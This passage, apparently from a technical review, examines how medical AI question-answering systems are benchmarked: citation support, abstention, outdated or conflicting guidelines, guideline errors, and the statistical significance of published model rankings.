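It is also odd that a response can closely follow retrieved text that doesn't answer the question. The model may have repeated an irrelevant passage, in which case its answer was probably wrong. Or the judge may have given a high adherence score to a correct answer that the model knew from training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of the questions accurately with no documents, so it must have known some of the material.

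A third possibility is that the search found the evidence but the check missed it. The check looks for the wording of the reference answer or a sentence with a very similar meaning. A passage that gives the same advice in a different form, such as a table of ages and intervals, could fail the check, and the label would then be wrong because the answer was properly supported.

The measure of accuracy is also loose. An answer counts as accurate if its overall meaning is similar enough to the reference, so an answer that gets a single threshold wrong could pass. With only 59 questions, the 33.9% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

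The idea behind *RAG-X* is still useful, because if a system answers correctly without relying on its evidence, users can't tell when its memory is out of date. A better version would record separately whether the answer is correct, whether the passages contain the answer, and whether they support what the model wrote. Researchers could then count the answers that were correct but unsupported, which seems to be what "lucky guess" means. Running the same questions without documents would also show which ones the model can answer from memory.

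### Citations from the web and from memory

In the quote study, the model had the right guideline section for most questions, but many people use chatbots that search the web or cite sources from memory. *SourceCheckup* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the web sources that models cite for medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, its LLM judge found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that models with retrieval also had this problem, even when their links worked.

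This finding is about whole responses, so it sounds worse than a figure for single claims would. If a response makes ten claims and each claim has a 93% chance of being supported, more than half of responses will contain at least one unsupported claim. *VERICITE* checked individual citations from four models that answered 500 biomedical questions using retrieved abstracts. Zhang and colleagues report that only a minority of the cited claims followed from their source. The low share may be partly due to a strict checker, since an inference model can reject a claim that a doctor would consider a fair summary.

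In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a cheaper checker, a three-billion-parameter model small enough to run on very large numbers of claims. They trained it on 1.5 million examples that other language models had written and labelled. It compares a claim with an article's title and abstract and rates the match on a five-point scale, from strong contradiction to strong agreement. On five sets of biomedical claims, the two versions of Med-V1 averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as GPT-5, compared with 51% for the small models they were built on.

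The team then used Med-V1 to check GPT-4o's and GPT-5's answers to 40 medical questions. They asked the models for citations in seven formats and looked up each citation in PubMed, the main database of medical research. The models seem to have cited from memory. The table gives the range of results across the five ordinary formats, such as American Medical Association style, and the result when the model had to give only an article's PubMed number.

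| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer, all formats | 5.1–7.4 | 18.6–36.3 |
| Claims unsupported by the article, ordinary formats (%) | 42.8–55.8 | 44.9–53.0 |
| Claims unsupported by the article, PubMed number only (%) | 96.3 | 85.7 |

These rates cover only citations that led to a real article. Between 17% and 55% of citations in the ordinary formats did not lead to one. Jin and colleagues count those as fabricated, although a mistake in a genuine reference could also make the lookup fail.

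A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. The PubMed numbers all led to articles, so a check for broken references would have found nothing wrong. But PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article, usually an irrelevant one. GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers. CPGBench found a similar weakness when models had to name the guideline behind a recommendation.

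The rates for the ordinary formats are probably too high, because Med-V1 checks claims against the abstract alone and marks a claim as unsupported if the evidence is only in the body of the article. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 cited statements from 6,152 clinical guidelines and found that the abstract at least partly supported 54.2% of them. By the same definition, about 46% of the citations in these expert-written guidelines would count as unsupported, which is within GPT-5's range but surely higher than the guideline panels' true error rate.

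The comparison isn't exact, because the team extracted the statements in different ways and guidelines rarely cite articles that don't exist. It still suggests that Med-V1 is better at ranking citation formats, or at flagging suspicious citations, than at measuring how often a model is wrong.

The guideline experiment was designed to pick out suspicious citations. Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the statements as contradicting their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32 as errors, 17 of which concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit.

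A human reviewer would therefore have to read roughly three flagged citations to find one real error, which is far less work than reading all 57,000. The confirmed errors also show a limit of any test that uses a guideline as its source. If a model repeats the sentence about exercise and cites the guideline, the cited text fully supports the claim, even though the research behind that sentence found something else.

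### Correcting an answer claim by claim

Developers can also run a support check before the doctor receives the answer, and use it to correct mistakes. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with guidelines for prostate and breast cancer, described in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. GPT-4o writes an answer from retrieved text and splits the answer into single facts, typically about seven. The system runs a new search for each fact and labels it true or false. GPT-4o rewrites the facts labelled false, the system checks them again up to three times, and GPT-4o then revises the whole answer.

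The new search for each fact matters because a passage that matches the question may not contain the evidence for every detail of the answer. New passages also gave better results than the original ones.

One test of the system used 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss patients with cancer. The reviewer judged that half of the answers improved and three (7.5%) got worse. On 60 questions that a doctor wrote from the guidelines, 10% of the answers improved and none got worse, mainly because the first answers contained few errors.

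The checker still missed more than half of the wrong facts, catching 46% in the tumour board cases and 47% in the written questions. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 80%, which seems to be the 78% from a third set of questions, which the team used to choose its prompts. The tumour board cases and written questions were new, so they give a better idea of what a hospital could expect. When the checker flagged a fact as false, it was right 85% of the time for the tumour board cases and every time for the written questions. A doctor could therefore take a warning seriously but should not treat the lack of one as proof that the answer is sound.

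### Showing the guideline without rewriting it

Other systems, like the University College London Hospital chatbot, display guideline text instead of writing an answer. *SafeLLM* compares several ways of doing this. In the main one, a language model picks the guideline that fits the question. It then receives the guideline with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, which ordinary software displays. The model writes none of the words that the doctor reads, so it can't invent a dose or turn "consider" into "must".

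A simpler method is to ask the model to copy out the relevant sentences, but it may alter them, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did in the quote study. *SafeLLM* also tests a prompt that asks for the fewest sentences needed to answer the question safely.

Three clinicians rated two of these methods on 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital. Both used the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
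|---|---|---|
| Just right | 60 | 49 |
| Minor omission | 8 | 18 |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 |
| Minor addition | 22 | 12 |
| Major addition | 6 | 1 |

The smallest safe set left out something important in one answer out of six. For a question on pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it gave the main treatment but omitted the follow-up with a cardiologist and the drug that protects the stomach. A check of support, such as a faithfulness score, would have missed these omissions.

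It is less clear that line numbers prevented major omissions. The line-number prompt told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt, whereas the other prompt asked for as few sentences as possible. Much of the difference may come from those instructions. A fairer test would give both methods the same instruction about how much text to select.

The ratings also have some weaknesses. The clinicians were among the study's authors, and they compared their ratings on only 12 questions. They judged four of the line-number answers irrelevant but recorded no major omission in any of those four, although an irrelevant answer presumably omits what the doctor asked for.

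Longer guidelines made selection harder. On NICE guidelines, which averaged more than 5,000 words in this test, GPT-5-mini selected lines totalling 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. Those lines contained 94% of the medical terms in the reference answers, but a doctor would have had to find them in more than a page of text. Another method, in which the model drafts an answer from memory and then picks guideline sentences to support or correct it, recovered 97% of the terms in 193 words.

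Extraction can also miss relevant text. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a similar system for research papers on language technology, used a small model trained to pick out relevant passages. That model found only 45% of the words that human annotators had marked as relevant. A general model, Mistral Small, found up to 73%, but about two thirds of what it selected was irrelevant. These figures may not hold for clinical guidelines, but they show that a system can avoid inventing text and still miss much of the evidence.

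Exact text can also mislead if the selected lines stop before a vital condition, as a badly split chunk can. *SafeLLM* picks one guideline per question, so it can't combine advice from several. It also leaves out tables and flowcharts, where many guidelines put their doses and decision rules.

The biggest drawback of extraction is that the system doesn't apply the guideline to the patient. For the 58-year-old man whose symptoms have lasted a month, it can display the recommendation with its 14-day limit, but the doctor has to notice that the patient falls outside that limit. This hardly matters for a short question such as "What is the dose of terlipressin?", where extraction is probably the safer choice. For a complicated patient, applying the guideline is the hard part, and a doctor may want help with it.

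A system could offer both by writing a short answer and showing the full recommendation beneath it, instead of a quote chosen by the model. The doctor could then see all the conditions, including any the answer left out. This would suit NICE's thrombolysis recommendation, which is about one sentence long. Where the advice is spread over several sections, the system would still have to choose what to show, and it could run the search for better quotes before displaying the answer.

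## When guidelines are silent, outdated or in conflict

Showing a doctor the full recommendation helps only if one exists for the patient and is still correct. Sometimes no guideline covers the case, the guideline is outdated or mistaken, or the organizations that issue guidelines disagree. A test that uses the guideline as an answer key can then mark good advice as wrong or bad advice as right.

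### Cases that no guideline covers

A good answer about the man with a month of symptoms would make clear that NICE has no recommendation on thrombolysis for older clots, and still help the doctor:

> He falls outside NICE's criteria for thrombolysis, and NICE recommends an anticoagulant. It does not say whether to use thrombolysis in older clots, but there is some evidence on this that a specialist could weigh.

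Doctors often look for such weaker evidence in case reports, which describe how colleagues diagnosed or treated one unusual patient. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called OGCaReBench from these reports. They first interviewed ten US physicians and learned that surgeons, internists and oncologists often turn to case reports when guidelines don't cover a case, while emergency doctors rarely do.

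The team collected 53,617 open-access case reports. To find cases that were still rare, they kept reports published after 2022 that few articles had cited, which left 28,219. They randomly selected 1,500 and had GPT-5.2 extract the patient's history, the reason standard care didn't work, and what was new in the report, such as an unusual test or treatment. GPT-5.2 then wrote questions that stop just before the new step and ask what to do next. Claude Opus 4 changed details such as the patient's age or added an unrelated illness, so that the questions no longer matched the reports exactly. Eight physicians rated the results from 1 to 5, and the team kept the 639 questions rated 4 or 5.

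Nine models gave free-text answers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the main step each answer recommended matched the one in the report. Physicians who reviewed 100 of these judgements agreed with 93% of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The middle column shows results with the best search method. Two models could not process five reports at once.

| Model | No documents | Five retrieved reports | Source report supplied |
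|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| o4-mini | 51.8 | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 48.2 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 72.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3-Med42 70B | 42.1 | – | 78.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 37.6 | – | 76.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 59.8 | 78.7 |

Retrieval added 23 to 30 percentage points, far more than Kim and colleagues found on exam questions, probably because few models have learned the details of one obscure report. Retrieving more reports sometimes lowered scores. MedGemma fell from 63.4% with one report to 59.8% with five, and OpenBioLLM fell from 63.1% with one to 47.6% with three. Three reports of average length are more text than OpenBioLLM can process.

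These gains are larger than a doctor could expect, because the report each question was based on stayed in the collection, and the search ranked it in the top five for 82.9% of the questions. A doctor with a new case would at best find a similar one, and in Wang and Chen's experiment related abstracts helped far less than the source abstract. Removing each source report before the search would make the test more realistic.

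The answer key is also weaker than a guideline. A case report describes what one team did, usually for one patient and without a comparison, so another step might have worked just as well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have several acceptable answers. The physicians rated whether the question and answer fitted together and required expertise, not whether a guideline covered the case.

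The scoring also penalizes careful answers. The prompt asked for one best answer, and the judge failed any response that was vague or gave the report's step as one option among several. The sample answer about the man with the clot would probably score zero. Even with the source report in the prompt, more than 40% of the errors of four leading models came from not doing the task as set, for example by combining several treatments or adding later steps. Some of those answers may have been reasonable. The scores are best read as measuring how often a model names the step that one medical team chose.

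### When the supplied text has no answer

A RAG system's collection can also lack the answer, and the system should then say so. *ClinicBot* (2026), which answers from the American Diabetes Association's standards of care, replies "Insufficient guideline evidence for this question" if the section it has picked doesn't contain enough evidence. Lewis and colleagues told the models they tested without retrieval to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" where that was the case. But all their questions came from NICE guidelines, so their test could not show whether a model would decline when it should.

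Models often ignore instructions to abstain. In a general, non-medical test, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gave 12 models passages that mentioned the right subjects but lacked the facts needed for an answer. The prompt told the models to abstain in such cases, but they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions.

*ClinTraceBench* (2026) is closer to medicine. It has 1,500 questions about facts that are missing from conversations based on patient records. The right response is always to say that the information is insufficient, and the table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered anyway.

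| Model | No record | Last visit only | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64.5 | 11.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5 | 10.5 | 30.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 100.0 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 79.6 | 7.4 | 25.3 |

All four models gave more unfounded answers with the whole record than with the last visit alone, probably because a longer text contains more that looks like an answer. The same could happen in a guideline system that passes ten chunks to the model instead of three. The extra chunks raise the chance that the right passage is included, but if it isn't, they also give the model more related text to build an answer from.

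A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on this test, so it also needs a measure of how often models decline questions they could answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), another general test, includes one. Llama-3.1-8B declined too often, while many other models filled gaps in the evidence with plausible claims.

A wrong passage is harder for a model to handle than a missing one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages in which the researchers had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. In the misleading case, the other passages contained no answer, so a model could detect the error only from its own knowledge. An outdated recommendation creates a similar problem, because it gives a clear answer that is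 no longer right.

Guidelines cover only part of many real questions. A doctor might ask whether the man with the clot needs an anticoagulant and when he can go back to work as a diver. If the guideline settles only the first part, the model should answer that part and say that the guideline doesn't cover the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) scores each part separately, because abstaining is right for some parts and wrong for others.

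### Making it worthwhile to abstain

On most benchmarks, an abstention and a wrong answer both score zero, so guessing can only help. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect this score from answering:

expected score = p − c(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability that the model is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the model has to be more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, it has to be more than 75% likely. The penalty should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do, so a question about a dose should have a higher penalty than a question about a leaflet.

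Test builders also need questions that the document collection can't answer. An easy way to get them is to ask each question twice, first with the source passage in the collection and then with it removed. The model should answer the first time and decline the second. Builders have to remove every passage that gives the answer, because the same advice may appear in more than one document, as the thrombolysis recommendation does.

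The format of the question also affects whether a model abstains. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even very accurate models often failed to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped consistently, while larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. This suggests that models fail to abstain partly because the format implies that they must choose. In a vignette with a missing fact, though, such an option would be a hint that something is missing.

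### Whether models repeat old advice

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on recommendations that had changed. They used language models to compare successive editions of published guidelines and pick out 721 differences. Each difference became a multiple-choice question, with the current advice, the old advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know" as options. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer for four of the 14 models tested. Invalid answers make up the rest.

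| Model | Current advice | Old advice | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |

When GPT-5 answered wrongly, it usually chose the old advice. The questions named the year of the guideline, which a doctor asking about a patient would rarely do, so outdated answers may be more common in practice.

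GPT-4o has by far the lowest accuracy, but it made only about half as many wrong choices as GPT-5. If a wrong choice lost 3 points and an invalid answer lost none, GPT-4o would average 0.172 points per question and GPT-5 0.169. Whether GPT-4o is much worse than GPT-5 or about as good therefore depends on how much harm a wrong choice does.

Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are better represented in the training data because more people have cited them. A doctor therefore can't rely on a model for everything published before its cutoff. When the question asked what the older edition of a guideline had advised, the models' accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its previous level. This matters to anyone reviewing whether a past treatment was right at the time.

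Search tools did not reliably solve the problem. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with one set of tools and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the tools found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it, and the model chose wrongly.

Models do better when they receive the old advice and the new evidence together, with dates. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, even the small Qwen3-4B retained outdated advice in only 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed and 3.0% for entirely new recommendations. A change from "offer" to "consider" is easy to overlook because the treatment stays the same. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence lowered the overall rate to 4.3%.

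### How an old document produces a faithful wrong answer

The bigger danger is that the model receives only the old text. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the bladder and urinary tract. The 2025 edition dropped its recommendations on the drug after the US approval for that cancer was withdrawn, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026).

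Suppose a hospital's RAG system contains both editions, and a doctor asks whether the drug is an option. The 2025 edition no longer recommends it, so the best match in a search for passages about the drug is likely to be the 2024 recommendation. The model then generates an answer that suggests considering the drug and cites that passage. The answer is faithful to its source but wrong, because the source is out of date.

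A deleted recommendation is harder to handle than a reversed one. When NICE reversed its advice on CT scans after an unexplained clot, it published a new recommendation that a search can find. After a deletion, the new edition may contain nothing that contradicts the old text.

Retrieving old documents can make a model perform worse than it would without retrieval. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated medical evidence overturned answers that models had got right on their own, and that the effect was stronger when the prompt told the model to follow the documents. Many guideline systems have such a prompt. Lewis and colleagues, for example, told their models to answer strictly from the NICE text provided. This discourages a model from making things up, but also from rejecting a passage it could recognise as out of date.

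Adding dates to the documents reduced the problem when the dates were reliable. But preferring the newest document could lower the ranking of old advice that still applies, such as NICE's thrombolysis recommendation. A better system would record whether each recommendation is in force, replaced or withdrawn, and someone would have to update that record with every new edition.

To test whether a model repeats outdated advice, benchmark builders could use recommendations that have changed and put both versions in the collection. They should count answers that repeat the old advice separately from other errors. They should also include some old recommendations that still apply, so that a model can't do well just by choosing the most recent one. A good answer gives the current advice and its date, and it should also mention the change if the doctor may remember the earlier version.

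Even the newest edition of a guideline can lag behind the research. The German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, dated from 2021. Work on a revision began in February 2024, but the new edition did not come out until October 2025. During that time, a model whose answers reflected the latest trials might have given better advice than the guideline and still lost marks.

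There is reason to doubt that models would often do so. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, describes an August 2025 experiment in which two models with web access tried to predict that revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.7% and o4-mini 40% on the 30 substantive changes. Both also overstated new evidence. For instance, they expected one drug combination to replace the standard one, but the committee kept both as options. A grader therefore shouldn't assume that a model that departs from an old guideline is more up to date. Graders would do better to ask the model separately for the guideline's advice and for any newer evidence that might change it.

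### When two issuing bodies disagree

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* explains that before 2025 the committee's decisions influenced who could get a vaccine and whether insurance paid for it. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional society of US children's doctors, approves its own vaccine schedule.

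The federal committee and the academy disagreed over hepatitis B vaccination at birth. In December 2025, the committee voted that if a mother had tested negative for the virus, the parents should decide with a clinician whether the baby gets a dose at birth. The academy continued to recommend that dose for all newborns. Both advised it for babies whose mothers had the infection. In January 2026, the health department changed the wider childhood schedule, as Axios reported. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that by August many paediatricians felt they could no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some were writing their own guidance.

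Suppose a test from early 2026 includes a question about whether a healthy newborn whose mother tested negative should get the vaccine at birth. The academy's advice is yes, while the federal committee leaves the decision to the parents and clinician. An answer key based on only one body's advice would mark the other's wrong. A good answer names both bodies, gives each one's advice with its date, and explains that they differ only for babies whose mothers tested negative. It can also discuss which body has the better evidence, provided it doesn't present one position as the only US recommendation. A rubric could give a point for each of these and deduct points for attributing either position to the wrong body.

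Few tests reward this. In the general questions of *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction between sources and abstained, whereas many models relied on one source without checking the others. Noticing the conflict helps, but a doctor who receives only a refusal still doesn't know what either guideline advises. In Med Evidence Bench, experts settled such conflicts in advance, so the test can't show whether a model would notice one.

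Limiting a chatbot to official sources may hide the disagreement without removing it. The US government launched a chatbot at America.gov in September 2026 and promised "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder put 37 questions to it for CBS News, including some about vaccines. A chatbot limited this way could report the federal vaccine schedule accurately, cite the right page and never mention that the academy disagrees. A citation check would miss this omission, so testers also need to compare the chatbot's answers with sources it doesn't use.

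Advice also varies between countries. May reports that in the lymphoma experiment, models writing for German-speaking doctors presented belinostat and pralatrexate, which are approved in the US, and darinaparsin, which is approved in Japan, as the current standard of care. CPGBench's regional results suggest a similar bias. If a test question doesn't state the country, the question writer is partly to blame for an answer that is right elsewhere. If it does, the answer is wrong, but graders should still record it separately from an invented treatment, because the developer needs to fix it differently, by adding local guidelines or telling the model where the user works.

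### Mistakes in the guideline itself

The lymphoma study also tested whether models could find errors in guidelines. It used 28 cancer guidelines, all updated in 2025, from Onkopedia, the portal of the blood and cancer specialists' societies in German-speaking countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, o4-mini checked the list, and the researchers verified what remained.

The models found a median of 16.5 errors of language and form per guideline. Most were grammatical mistakes, but some were misspelt names of diseases or chemotherapy protocols. A misspelt protocol name could affect a RAG system, because a keyword search for the correct name would miss it.

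The researchers counted content errors separately and found some in most of the guidelines. They classed none as severe, meaning directly dangerous to a patient, but several as moderate. One guideline had a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The error could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and changed their first treatment. Other errors included imprecise thresholds for cancer stages and mixed-up units for biomarkers. One guideline still described a maintenance treatment as off-label, although regulators had recently extended its approval.

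The number of errors may be higher, since no one reread the guidelines in full to see what the models had missed. The check cost less than $0.50 in computing and took 10 to 15 minutes of a person's time per guideline, so benchmark builders could run it on their source documents before writing any questions.

An error in a guideline, like the one in the Sokal formula, can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. A closed-book model that has learned the correct formula would calculate the right risk but lose marks, while a RAG system that followed the guideline would get full marks for both accuracy and faithfulness. Benchmark builders can look for such cases by asking clinicians to review questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. This won't catch errors that the models have also learned.

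A good answer would use the correct formula and point out the discrepancy, but models may not do this unprompted. When asked to draft the lymphoma update but not to look for errors, they copied an invalid trial number from a published paper. Researchers could test this directly by altering a dose or formula in some guideline passages and leaving others unchanged. A model would gain points for flagging altered passages and lose points for flagging unchanged ones.

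## What a benchmark score does and does not show

A benchmark score can mislead even when the answer key is a correct guideline. In June 2026, two studies compared leading general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with citations. Both used real questions from doctors. OpenEvidence ranked well behind the general models in one study and first in the other.

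### Two studies with opposite rankings

The first study, by Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. The researchers also tested UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of a reference work for doctors. They used 500 questions from MedQA (a public set in the style of the US licensing exam), 500 HealthBench items, and 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to their hospital's internal version of GPT. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*.

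| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' own questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Twelve physicians graded the answers to the doctors' own questions, and three of them scored each answer. The general models did better on most individual questions as well as on average, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Google's AI search summaries, which the researchers included for comparison, scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems.

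UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. If each refusal received the lowest mark of 1, the answers that UpToDate did give would have averaged about 3.68, about the same as the general models. Its low average may therefore reflect refusals more than bad answers.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. For each question, practising physicians in the relevant specialty compared two anonymous answers. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came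 first for clinical usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources.

These comparisons rank the systems but don't measure how many answers were wrong. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest. When only a verdict of "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from +24.7 to +9.6. The median physician spent 127 seconds reading a pair of answers and giving five ratings, which leaves little time to look anything up. In the main analysis, physicians also rated source quality without seeing the citations. Their ratings are therefore probably closer to an expert's first impression than to a check against a guideline.

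### Why the rankings differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from NYU's internal GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians; three AI models for the public benchmarks | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method for real questions | Scored each answer by itself | Compared two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Typed questions in by hand | Used a programming interface (API) |
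| Questions published | A sample | All |

Each team took its real questions from the users of one kind of product. Doctors may ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a reference tool, and OpenEvidence has presumably tuned its product to the questions it receives. In Palmer (2026), *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, the NYU study's senior author, Eric Oermann, also says that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. That explanation is doubtful, because Feng and colleagues print 20 of their questions, chosen at random, and none is longer than a sentence.

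The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both teams used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored far below the general models on it in the NYU study, yet Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, with an accuracy score of +14.1. The two teams may have drawn different questions from HealthBench, but they also graded the answers differently. The NYU team used AI models to grade the answers, and HealthBench's criteria give credit for particular points in an answer. Feng's physicians chose the answer they thought was better.

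Replacing physicians with AI models would probably not have reversed the result by itself. Feng and colleagues had three models repeat the physicians' comparisons, and the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. Grading against fixed criteria instead of comparing answers directly may matter more. The products had also changed between the studies, and the NYU team used OpenEvidence's website while Feng's team used its API. To separate these causes, someone would have to run both sets of questions on the same product versions and grade all the answers both ways, and the NYU questions would have to be public.

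Both studies also involve competing interests. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence claimed the NYU researchers had asked it for API access to build a competing product, and that their paper appeared after it declined. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence proposed another comparison to the second group of researchers.

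OpenEvidence then supplied the questions for that study, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid the 1.2% who took part. Feng's team had no affiliation with the company, fixed its analysis in advance and did the statistics without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against a biased analysis, but not a favourable choice of questions or an unusual group of participants. OpenEvidence's accuracy score was +33.8 among graders who had an account with it and +22.6 among those who didn't, so familiarity may have helped it but doesn't account for its lead.

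Other tests give mixed results on whether clinical tools outperform general models. Palmer describes the NOHARM test, in which four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases and general models in 8.9% to 24.6%. These results favour the clinical tools, but they don't include UpToDate's. In Med Evidence Bench, OpenEvidence ranked first of ten systems on laboratory records but seventh on standardised cases, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, a general model, ranked seventh on the records and second on the standardised cases. A hospital can therefore learn more from results on the kind of question its doctors ask than from an overall ranking.

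None of these comparisons shows whether medical specialisation itself helps. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that medical and general systems also differ in generation, scale of training and overall ability. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the specialised search or training, as Vollmer and colleagues did with retrieval.

### How much of a difference is chance

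The best system on GuidelineQA, the set of 59 questions about US prevention guidelines, answered 42 accurately, or 71%. With another 59 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the rate it would achieve over many such questions:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 42 correct answers out of 59, the interval runs from 59% to 81%. The table applies the formula to some published differences.

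| Test | Scores (%) | 95% intervals (%) | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidelineQA, 59 questions | Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval 71, without 35 | 59–81 and 24–48 | Yes |
| CancerGUIDE, 121 patients | GPT-5 36.4, Llama 3.3 70B 11.2 | 28–45 and 7–18 | Yes |
| MedQA, 500 questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro 97.4, OpenEvidence 89.6 | 95.6–98.5 and 86.6–92.0 | Yes |
| MedQA, 500 questions | GPT-5.2 94.2, OpenEvidence 89.6 | 91.8–95.9 and 86.6–92.0 | Yes |
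| MedQA, 500 questions | Claude Opus 4.6 90.2, OpenEvidence 89.6 | 87.3–92.5 and 86.6–92.0 | No |

The interval for the difference between GPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence runs from about 1 to 8 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the slight overlap between their individual intervals doesn't mean the difference is due to chance.

On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, out of 500. When two systems answer the same questions, only those that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. Even if Claude and OpenEvidence differed on just those three questions, two equally good systems would split them three to nil, either way, a quarter of the time. So the MedQA results support the claim that general models beat clinical tools for Gemini and GPT-5.2, but not for Claude.

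The guideline knowledge questions in Med Evidence Bench are too easy to rank the ten models tested. The best model got 318 of 319 right and the worst got 311. A gap of seven questions would be hard to explain by chance if the two models had been chosen in advance, but some gap between the best and worst of ten would appear even if all ten were equally good.

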